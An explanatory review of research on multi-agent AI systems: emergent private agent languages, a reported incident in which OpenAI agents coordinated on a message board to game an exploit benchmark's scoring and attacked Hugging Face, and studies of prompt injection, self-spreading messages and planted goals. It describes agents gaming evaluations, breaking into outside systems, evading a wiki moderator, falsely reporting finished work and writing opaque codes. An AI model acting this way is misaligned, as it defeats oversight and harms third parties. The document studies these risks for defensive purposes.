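*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents began by communicating in plain English. Within several rounds, one instruction shrank from a full sentence to five characters, "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to write in code, and they had no need to hide anything.

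Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, identify three conditions for a new language to emerge:

- The agents are under pressure to communicate efficiently.
- They run on strong models.
- They have a "postmortem" stage between rounds in which they can agree on conventions.

Agents learn an existing language more easily than they invent a new one. Newcomers learned a language just by seeing it in use, and so did agents on weaker models that couldn't have invented it. A group may therefore need only a few agents on stronger models to create a language that everyone uses.

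It is debatable whether these codes are a language. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that they were compositional, meaning that smaller meaningful parts combine into longer messages, and that agents could build new forms from them. To take an invented example, if "ka" means "press" and "ro" means "left side", an agent can understand "karo" without having seen it before. A list of abbreviations doesn't allow this. But compressed English could also be compositional, and these agents began with English sentences, so some of their codes may be closer to shorthand than to a new language, though a reader would need a key in either case.

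Agents' language can also become hard to understand without getting shorter. Emergence, an AI company in New York, let agents running on eight models live together in simulated worlds for 16 days. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), DeepSeek agents began calling an agent that makes tools for others a "forge-smith". Mistral agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that past behaviour counts. An Anthropic agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently meaning a study that had improved after three independent reviews.

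That sentence is no shorter than the plain version, so pressure to be brief can't explain it. Unlike "@D8fB", it uses English words and grammar, and a patient reader can work out some of the slang from context. But Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that up to half of all messages were indecipherable in some of the worlds. The title suggests that the agents meant to exclude people, but jargon can do so without anyone intending it.

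### Keeping messages readable

Schmidt Sciences gives three reasons to worry about codes that people can't read. Such codes make it harder to notice when agents cheat or collude, harder to trace how they reached a result, and impossible for a person to take over from an agent partway through. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face also developed their own shorthands.

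The most direct precaution is to remove one of the conditions under which codes emerge. A developer could stop rewarding short messages or leave out the stage in which agents agree on conventions. Without that stage, however, agents would lose a chance to correct real misunderstandings, and newcomers could still learn an existing code.

Longer messages cost more money and take more time, but the increase is smaller than the increase in characters. Models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. An instruction of 20 English words has about 120 characters, 24 times as many as "@D8fB". But it takes only about 27 tokens, while an odd string of five characters may take four or five. Writing the instruction in English would therefore cost roughly five to seven times as much as writing the string.

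Some developers may deliberately give up readability to use fewer tokens. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes a method in which agents invent compact notations for their reasoning, whether or not people can read them. The system tests the notations and keeps those that produce correct answers with fewer tokens.

A protocol with fixed fields and a short list of permitted values keeps messages readable but makes it harder for agents to report anything unexpected. Adding a free-text field solves that problem but also lets the agents write in code again.

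Mixing models may also help. Downes (2026) reports in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that agents in the Emergence experiment developed less slang when their group included different models. But a mixed group may coordinate less easily than copies of one model, and GlossoGen's results suggest that mixing strong and weak models wouldn't remove a code that had already emerged.

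Developers could also check messages as agents send them. For example, a model outside the group could try to restate each message in plain English and return any it couldn't restate to the sender. This would add a step to every exchange and sometimes block legitimate technical terms. Requiring agents to add each new abbreviation to a glossary would take less work, but someone would have to check that the agents used the terms as defined.

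Even after agents have developed a code, it may be possible to translate it. Levy, Paradise and colleagues used machine translation to decipher messages between agents that had developed their own language in training (*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*). Since weaker models could learn GlossoGen's languages from use, a monitoring model with the full record of messages might learn them too. Developers could check its translations by replacing the coded messages with the English versions and rerunning the exchange. If the receiving agent then acted differently, the translation probably missed something.

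## What about 1,200 unsupervised agents did in July 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the agents both a task and a way to communicate. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents found its own way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, and used it to organise itself. These agents were among tens of thousands that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. They tried to cheat the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

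Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the group worked. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' message board and the records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' written reasoning.

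About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly nine in ten ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had given the group a leader, a message format or rules for working together.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string called a flag. One agent, PHASEONE10841, worked out that the flaw in its task could never lead to the flag. Late on 8 July, it posted a short request for ideas in a place where other agents could read it.

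Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Newcomers had no instructions, but they could read and imitate what earlier agents had written. Later growth also came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which found the board too.

Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, apparently without PHASEONE10841 knowing, but the newer one soon became far more popular. Wijk and colleagues don't explain why, but a meeting place is more useful when more agents use it, so an early lead probably tended to grow, as it does in the naming game.

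By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The table shows the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify.

| Type of message | Number, 7 to 13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to pause | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

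The agents also shared 5,161 files. They had to cut these into nearly a million pieces because each entry on the board could hold only a short text.

The categories are rough because they depend mainly on how a message began, for instance with "ASK" or "RESULT". Answers count as information, which helps explain why there were almost two information messages for every question. Agents used the board as a shared store, but also to broadcast news and make on-demand requests. At least 24,778 messages were replies that named a sender or a recipient.

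How well a discovery spread seems to have depended on how the agent presented it. At least three agents apparently found one technique before the agent whose version caught on. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after its discovery, and the other two don't seem to have posted ready-to-use code with instructions. The later agent did, and others were soon testing it.

### How conventions arose

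The first convention was to begin every message with "zz". The tool that agents normally used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages appeared at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an existing entry that happened to start with the same letters.

Agents took longer to adopt mailboxes. The board began as one long list, which had grown to 14 MB by the evening of 9 July. The agent AIC71C created a mailbox, a separate folder for messages meant for it, and announced this on the board, but no agent ever posted to the mailbox.

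About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same problem and apparently came up with the same solution independently. It opened an inbox and asked others to put their replies in it. A few minutes later, it looked for an inbox belonging to 23619B, which seems to have had the same task. There wasn't one, so it sent 23619B an ordinary message.

About five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox, and by 11 July 23619B had opened its own. Another agent opened an inbox about eight hours after 23619E did. Seven minutes later, a different agent looked at that inbox and made one too, reasoning that its own inbox would be shorter than the full list. That agent's inbox collected 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages through mailboxes.

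It's unclear why the second attempt succeeded, but it may have helped that 23619E's partners wrote to it repeatedly, while AIC71C had mainly asked one agent for one result. Mailboxes also had a practical advantage over the long list, whereas no letter in the naming game was better than another.

Agents also made rules for managing what they shared. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to pause and "VETO" to reject a proposal, and they called the agent responsible for a file or project its "owner". No agent could enforce these rules, so they worked only when others chose to follow them.

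In one team, only the owner of a shared file could change it. The file disappeared, and the owner, B, didn't respond. Another member, D, had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It remembered that a third member, C, had once waited in a similar situation and then stepped in. D followed this precedent by announcing a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

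The same procedure failed when another agent rushed it. This agent proposed a riskier step and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. Nobody answered in time, so it went ahead. A veto is of little use if agents don't have time to read the proposal, and no agent had the authority to insist on a longer wait.

Any agent could post under any name. At around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names and posted as another agent, setting off an unwanted response. About half an hour later, an agent called CDA23 started signing its messages with a secret key. Only an agent with that key could produce a valid signature. CDA23 also published a matching key that any agent could use to check the signatures.

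Eighteen other agents published keys over about the next two and a quarter hours, and the group had sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that this agent had a right to the name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. CDA23 was coordinating many of the other agents that day, and Wijk and colleagues think it introduced signatures largely to prove who was giving orders such as "HOLD" and "GO".

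### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer, and it asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over its research and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects.

The successor also called itself PHASEONE. It noticed that agents were duplicating each other's work, decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything", and began assigning projects to particular agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators emerged. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

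Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on, as winners can in the contract net. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. But about nine in ten assignments came from other agents, so the group had several centres of activity rather than a single leader.

Assignments also explain only part of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 wanted information about how the evaluation scored their answers, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because the project served an aim they already had. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check this AI analysis carefully.

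Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. They included all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but it's impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to losing the coordinators, because so many other agents stopped at the same time.

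The board remained, and CDA23 was coordinating other agents on it the next day. Agents that discovered the board after 13 July also adopted signed messages, so the group's conventions could outlast the agents that had created them.

### Agents that risked their own task

Only an agent willing to risk failing could answer some of the group's questions. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the evaluation scores it. It could arrange for information to reach the others afterwards, but a mistake might ruin its own submission.

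An agent called 49903 suggested such experiments on 9 July, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried them. Interest then faded until the coordinator revived the project, putting several agents in charge in turn and telling them to recruit volunteers with little budget left. After many failed attempts, one volunteer learned a little about the scoring, with technical help from about six others.

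Agent 49903 cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the risk to its task was more than 10% and might be above 20%, while the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases.

Another agent, 53927, agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. It promised to report back, but the test ended its run and it never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents grew more worried and warned the whole board not to repeat the test.

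Recruiters sometimes put pressure on volunteers. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in a test that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay the test by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A decided to keep its promise, though it's unclear whether it ran the test.

This is very different from Yadav and colleagues' game, in which o3 often withheld information it could have sent for free. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to use the others' work without contributing, and only a few explicit trades. One likely reason for the difference is that agents in the game earned money only for their own tasks, whereas the agents on the board were looking for a method that could help all of them.

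The sacrifices were also smaller than they seem. Many of the volunteers had already obtained their flags by unintended means and believed they would fail the evaluation for it. One agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its prospects might already be "near zero", so it would lose little by helping.

That belief was wrong. OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so these agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Some of them instead gave up the task to help the group solve a problem that didn't exist.

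### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the outside report, describes much the same organisation. Some agents looked for flaws or login details, while others concentrated on communication or coordination. Agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help with something else, and the others waited when one agent asked them to hold while it prepared its next step. But OpenAI says the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Another agent complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking a shared queue.

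Some agents read the board, judged that the others were doing something unethical and refused to take part. Others stayed but objected to particular steps. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed it, and the first dropped the idea.

Agents sometimes treated approval from a peer as if it came from someone with authority. One agent stopped because a planned action seemed unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

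The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main cause was the search for solutions to the tasks, but also that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scoring. In the outside analysis of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. These motives overlap, and the accounts aren't fully independent because OpenAI's investigation drew on the outside one.

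OpenAI's agents had used improvised message boards before. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that appear to have been OpenAI's, most of them on a little-used German wiki where the agents began sharing answers in June 2026. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the agents made backup pages when a moderator began deleting theirs. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that researchers later found ten more such sites, most of which nobody had yet traced to a company.

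### Why the agents organised so quickly

Many agents had the same problem because they were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

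Agents with different tasks usually have little reason to work together, but these agents had one because a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. They also rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

The agents had probably learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and believes this also taught them to collaborate without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents had left notes for each other on shared systems, and the training had reinforced the habit. The July group had no central authority, but many of its members may already have been inclined to answer requests and accept work from peers.

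Most of the agents also ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. The researchers suggest that similar models working on similar tasks may share enough context to fill in the gaps. A group of different models might have needed longer messages and more time to agree on conventions.

OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, adding the usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. The tests don't show that these additions would also make agents less likely to organise themselves for an acceptable purpose.

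The evidence about the group's size and activity is fairly strong. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records. They had to estimate the times of most individual actions, but the typical error was about 12 seconds where they could check.

Wijk and colleagues' account of what the agents were thinking, and how well they worked together, is less certain. The records were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although the same model had taken part in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. OpenAI also limited the dates and questions the investigation could cover, and it could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues say that,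 except where they note it, nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions.

### What this suggests for legitimate work

Agents don't need to be cheating to use mailboxes, assign work or hand over notes. In the first hours, most of the discussion on the board was about finding valid solutions, although the agents weren't supposed to collaborate. Long-running agents with a common problem and a place to write could probably organise themselves in similar ways for legitimate work. Designers could then provide the board and let the agents develop some of the structure themselves.

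It's much less clear whether this would make them more productive. No comparison group had the same tasks and budgets but couldn't communicate. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached. This is most convincing for experiments in which one agent had to stop while others continued. But the group never found the general way to fool the scoring it was looking for, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

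Agents with separate, solvable tasks might also share less, because helping others would take time from work they expected to finish. We can't tell from the July group whether such agents would still volunteer for risky experiments, or whether an appointed coordinator would have done better than the ones that emerged. Researchers could test both questions by giving agents solvable tasks and an official message board, then comparing them with a group that can't communicate and a group with an appointed coordinator, all on the same total budget.

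## How wrong or harmful knowledge spreads through a group

Agents that can easily share useful findings can also easily share bad ones. Soltoggio and colleagues name two main risks. First, knowledge from a peer may be false, either by mistake or because someone designed it to deceive, and fast, automatic exchange makes the consequences worse. Second, agents could acquire harmful abilities and pass them on before people have time to act. Deleting the knowledge from some agents, or shutting those agents down, might then achieve little because others would still have it. If no one governs the group, it may also be unclear who is responsible.

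They also argue that a group without a centre could be safer than a centralised one. Many independent agents, possibly with different goals, could form a "diverse and resilient democracy of AI" and act as a counterweight to a few large central models. A mistake by one small agent should also do less damage than a mistake by a single model that controls everything. But this holds only if bad knowledge stops before it reaches most of the group, and if the agents don't all make the same mistake.

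### When a bad record spreads and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. The same idea works for a bad record in a group of agents. If an adopter is an agent that accepts the record and passes it on, then

reproduction number = peers that read each adopter × chance that a reader adopts

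Suppose six peers read from each agent that has adopted a bad record, and each peer adopts it with probability 0.3. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, so each adoption leads to 1.8 more on average and the record spreads. If the chance of adoption halves, the reproduction number falls to 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and the record dies out after about ten adoptions in total.

| Round | New adopters at 1.8 | New adopters at 0.9 |
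|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 357 | 0.3 |

These are averages for a very large group. Even with a reproduction number of 1.8, there is a 12% chance (0.7⁶) that none of the first six readers adopts the record, and about a 19% chance that it dies out at this or another early stage. A record that survives spreads more slowly later, as more of its readers already have it. If each adopter's readers are a random sample of the group, about 73% of the agents eventually adopt it.

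Rounds can be very short. If agents read each other's messages once a minute, about 800 agents will have adopted the record after ten minutes, and a person who checks on the group every hour would notice far too late. Soltoggio and colleagues' concern about harmful abilities is largely about this speed.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model agents adopt messages designed to spread. Each message contained instructions to perform an action, save the message and pass it on. An agent carrying the message exchanged texts with a new agent. The software then cleared both agents' working memory, so the message could remain only in files they had saved.

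Agents that saved the message in their core instructions file, which the software loads at the start of every session, infected 55% of the new agents they met. Agents that saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. Since 88% of adopters used the core file, the overall rate was about 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule is that a message spreads if each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of adoption. Slightly more than two meetings per agent would therefore be roughly enough here.

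That is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers had repeatedly selected and rewritten the messages to make them spread, and most of the agents had nothing else to do. When agents had coding tasks, those carrying a message often got distracted and didn't pass it on.

### How the shape of the network changes the result

How far a bad record spreads can depend on the shape of the network, even when each agent has six readers and the chance of adoption is the same. In a long ring where each agent's readers are its three nearest neighbours on either side, a bad record always stops eventually, even if the chance of adoption is 0.3. Only six links lead past any given point on the ring, and the chance that all of them fail is at least 12%, so the record soon reaches a point it can't pass. Neighbours also read many of the same agents, so some of an adopter's six readers will already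 have the record.

Hubs have the opposite effect. Suppose that in a group of 100, 90 agents each read four peers and have four readers, while ten hubs each read 24 peers and have 24 readers. The average is still six. But the hubs do 40% of the reading, so each hub is much more likely than another agent to come across the record, and it then passes the record to more agents. A new adopter has an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24 = 12 readers.

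| Network | Chance of adoption 0.3 | Chance of adoption 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Six random readers each | Spreads (1.8) | Dies out (0.9) |
| Long ring, six nearest neighbours | Dies out | Dies out |
| Ten hubs among 100 agents | Spreads (3.6) | Spreads (1.8) |

Making agents twice as cautious stops the record from spreading in the random network but not in the network with hubs. A shared store can act as an even larger hub.

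Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two networks in a team of six agents working on a software project. One agent had instructions to win the others over to an ideology, such as devotion to whales or the dominance of AI over people. Adoption was much lower when this agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest, than when it could message all five directly. The ideology usually didn't spread beyond the teammate in between. But the researchers had developed the persuasive messages in the fully connected team, so part of the difference may be because the messages suited that network better.

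### Honest errors repeated as fact

False knowledge can spread through a group without an attacker. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out that agents that would never spread misinformation on their own can still amplify a false belief together. This happens through an information cascade, in which agents treat their peers' conclusions as if they were independent evidence.

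Suppose each agent's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the agents announce their answers one after another. If the first two agents are both wrong, their two votes outweigh the third agent's own evidence, so it repeats the wrong answer even if its evidence is right. All later agents are in the same position, so their private evidence no longer affects the answers. The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the process in effect starts again. The group therefore ends up wrong in 9 ÷ (49 + 9), or about 16%, of cases. If 100 agents voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

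An agent can also start such an error by misreporting its own work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six live agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents had email, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they talked to people and each other on Discord. They often reported finishing things they hadn't done. One agent, Ash, said it had deleted a secret when it had only reset its email account, and the secret was still recoverable. Anyone who relied on that report would have wrongly believed the secret was gone.

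Even a true record can do harm if agents apply it where it doesn't belong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that build on their own experience, lists this as one of its main findings. For example, an agent may learn that offering a refund pleased one customer, and then offer refunds to everyone.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 11 models for this kind of mistake. They gave each model 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with and without a memory of actions that had earned good feedback. Ten models became less safe with the memory. In customer service, their rates of unsafe responses rose from 0% (10% for one model) to between 90% and 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses either way.

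The experiment covered few cases, used another language model to judge which responses were unsafe, and didn't test how such lessons pass between agents. But a shared store that accepts only successful attempts, like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, would select records in much the same way and make them available to the whole group.

### Planted records

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent is likely to read, a method known as prompt injection. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, the attack ends when the session does. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the danger is greater with agents that learn, because they may save the planted instructions as a memory, train on them or build them into a tool. The instructions can then keep influencing the agent after the attacker has left,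 and shared memory can spread them from one compromised agent to the rest of the group.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a live case in which a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent he didn't own, to write a "constitution" for a chat server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and on one of these Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

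Ash then sent the link to another agent and explained the document, although the researcher hadn't told it to and the document contained no instruction to share it. The tampered document therefore reached a second agent without further help from the person who had tampered with it. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the second agent followed the document, so this is evidence only that the agent was exposed to it.

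After the two weeks, another researcher posed as Ash's owner and accused an invented person of planning violence. On her instructions, Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts within minutes. Agents also resisted some attempts. One agent decoded a disguised message instructing other agents to send out their identifiers and post false news, and refused to publish it. These are selected cases from an exploratory study, so they show what can happen but not how often.

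Planted messages can also change as they spread. When agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study passed on an ideology in their own words, it often became milder or vaguer. One message began as a call for AI rights and ended, after several steps, as a promise to treat other minds as real. Another began as praise for American technology and ended as praise for the agents' own operating system. The changed versions still spread as well as the originals. Messages that included instructions to copy them word for word changed much less.

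Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, but some still passed from agent to agent on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one with instructions to delete the files in a user's home directory and another with instructions to download and run a program from an unknown source. A message with instructions to leak secrets had some success with Gemini but never spread among the Claude agents.

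### Goals left in memory for later agents

A harmful record can also come from a member of the group. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave an agent a harmful goal that it couldn't yet carry out. In 71% of runs, a later agent with ordinary instructions picked up the goal and acted on it. The rate was 34% when a language model screened each memory before it was saved. Even when the agents had no memory tool, the rate was 11%, because they left notes in ordinary files.

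The researchers had put the goal into the first agent's instructions, so these figures don't show how often agents would develop such goals themselves. Without those instructions, no agent pursued the goal. In a broader set of runs, the rate was 58% when the instructions stated the goal and 18% when they only described what the agent valued.

A goal saved as a note in memory can do harm even with a low reproduction number. It doesn't need to pass from agent to agent, because every new agent that loads the memory reads the note. In some of Das and colleagues' tests, a note was still effective after 100 unrelated sessions, and a weaker model could leave a goal that a stronger one then carried out.

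### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A record can also influence an agent without containing anything that a reader would recognise as harmful. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that have no obvious connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
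2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. Its answers contain no mention of cats.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on these numbers alone.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats, in the same enthusiastic tone as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model.

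A fondness for cats is harmless, but a harmful trait that spread the same way would be very hard to detect by reading the data. Checking that the answers are correct might not help either. In SAPO, for example, a correct attempt could still pass a trait to the nodes that train on it.

If the effect occurs only between closely related teachers and students, groups of copies, such as the eight Qwen2.5 models in SAPO's main experiment, are the most exposed, and mixing models would offer some protection. The training method may also matter. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to training with LoRA modules instead of changing the whole model. This explanation is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

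Even agents that exchange only text and never retrain may not be entirely safe from this route. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite a study in which an agent used subliminal learning to shift the dispositions of agents it interacted with, without either side noticing.

### Why agents on Moltbook became harder to attack

The evidence that agents pick up bad habits from each other is mixed. In the same February 2026 report that found memory made most models less safe, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents can post. The agents could rewrite their own core instructions in response to what they read. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt-injection attacks on each.

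| Model | Successful attacks before (of 30) | Successful attacks after (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

All four models became somewhat harder to attack, though for two of them the difference was a single case. The evidence is narrow because all the improvements come from one rewritten file, and another agent might have learned something quite different from the same forum.

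Liu and colleagues think the agents became more cautious because Moltbook was full of warnings. Of the 100 most popular posts, 38 were about safety or attacks, as were about a quarter of posts chosen at random. The researchers suspect that people influenced what was posted there. In their memory experiment, by contrast, the stored experiences rewarded shortcuts. The two results are compatible because agents can absorb either caution or recklessness from their surroundings.

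Whether a harmful message spreads probably also depends on the setting. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook and tried to develop messages that would spread on it, but the methods that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents trusted forum posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts drowned out the planted ones. On the real forum, the researchers found several attempts to spread such messages but no sign that any had been very successful. Ash, by contrast, was dealing with a patient human attacker who had first won its cooperation.

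The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attack succeeds against one agent, while Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an agent passes a message on. A group could become harder to attack successfully from outside while its agents still readily accept messages from each other.

### Whether variety protects a group

Soltoggio and colleagues' case for many independent agents is strongest when the agents fail in different ways. Suppose five agents check a record, and each misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the fault in only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of cases. But if they all miss the same faults, the group misses 20%, just as a single agent would.

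Shapira and colleagues observed something close to the second case. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. He claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

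Copies of the same model don't always make the same mistakes, though. Another researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Mira moved it because the request came from someone it had been discussing research with. Doug refused. When the two agents later discussed the requests, Doug warned Mira that they looked like manipulation, and Mira became more careful. At least in this case, different experiences had led the two copies to different judgements, and communication spread the more cautious one.

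Running some agents on a more resistant model can provide more protection. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the messages even when they were already in its core instructions, and instead deleted them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to persuade as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If half of the readers in the earlier example ran on a model that never adopts the record, the average chance of adoption would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the reproduction number from 1.8 to 0.9, which would stop the spread in a well-mixed group.

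It would work less well if agents mainly talked to others like themselves, because the record could still spread among susceptible agents. Systems that choose partners by similarity, such as DeLAMA and MOSAIC, might encourage this.

Different models can also share a weakness. The ten models that became less safe with a memory of past successes came from eight developers. Messages that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. Giving agents different personalities didn't reliably protect them either. One agent that spoke like a pirate still adopted a harmful message, in pirate language.

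None of these experiments tests exactly the kind of group Soltoggio and colleagues propose, whose members have different goals, or compares such a group with a central model under the same attack. Pierucci and colleagues suggest varying how alike the agents in a group are to find out whether similarity causes harmful cascades, but they report no results.

Variety also limits how agents can share knowledge, because they need a lot in common to exchange masks or very short messages. A more varied group may have to share text or data instead, which almost any agent can use, including agents that would be better off rejecting them.

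## Checking, containing and recalling shared knowledge

An agent that receives a record from a peer can ask where it came from, test it, and compare it with what other peers report. If a bad record gets through, the group can limit how far it travels, notice that it is spreading, and try to remove it. Each of these safeguards misses some bad records, and most also block or remove some good ones.

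### Establishing who sent it

A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Requiring signatures would expose an agent posting under another's name, as one did in the July 2026 group shortly before its members began signing. A signature doesn't show that the message is true, because an agent with a broken sensor signs wrong readings just as it signs correct ones.

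A signature also identifies only the latest sender. If agent B repeats agent A's claim in its own words, B's signature doesn't identify A. To trace the claim back to A, the group needs provenance, a record of where the claim came from and which agents passed it on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every stored memory include its source, the time of writing, later changes, known conflicts and any withdrawal. Each claim's history should also show which agents introduced, checked and reused it.

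Provenance helps an agent count its evidence correctly. If five peers make the same claim but four of them got it from the fifth, the agent has one piece of evidence, not five. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which a system blocked all 25 skills that would have drawn on records from only one cluster of contributors. But the test assumed that the system already knew which contributors belonged together, and contributors who coordinate can make themselves look varied.

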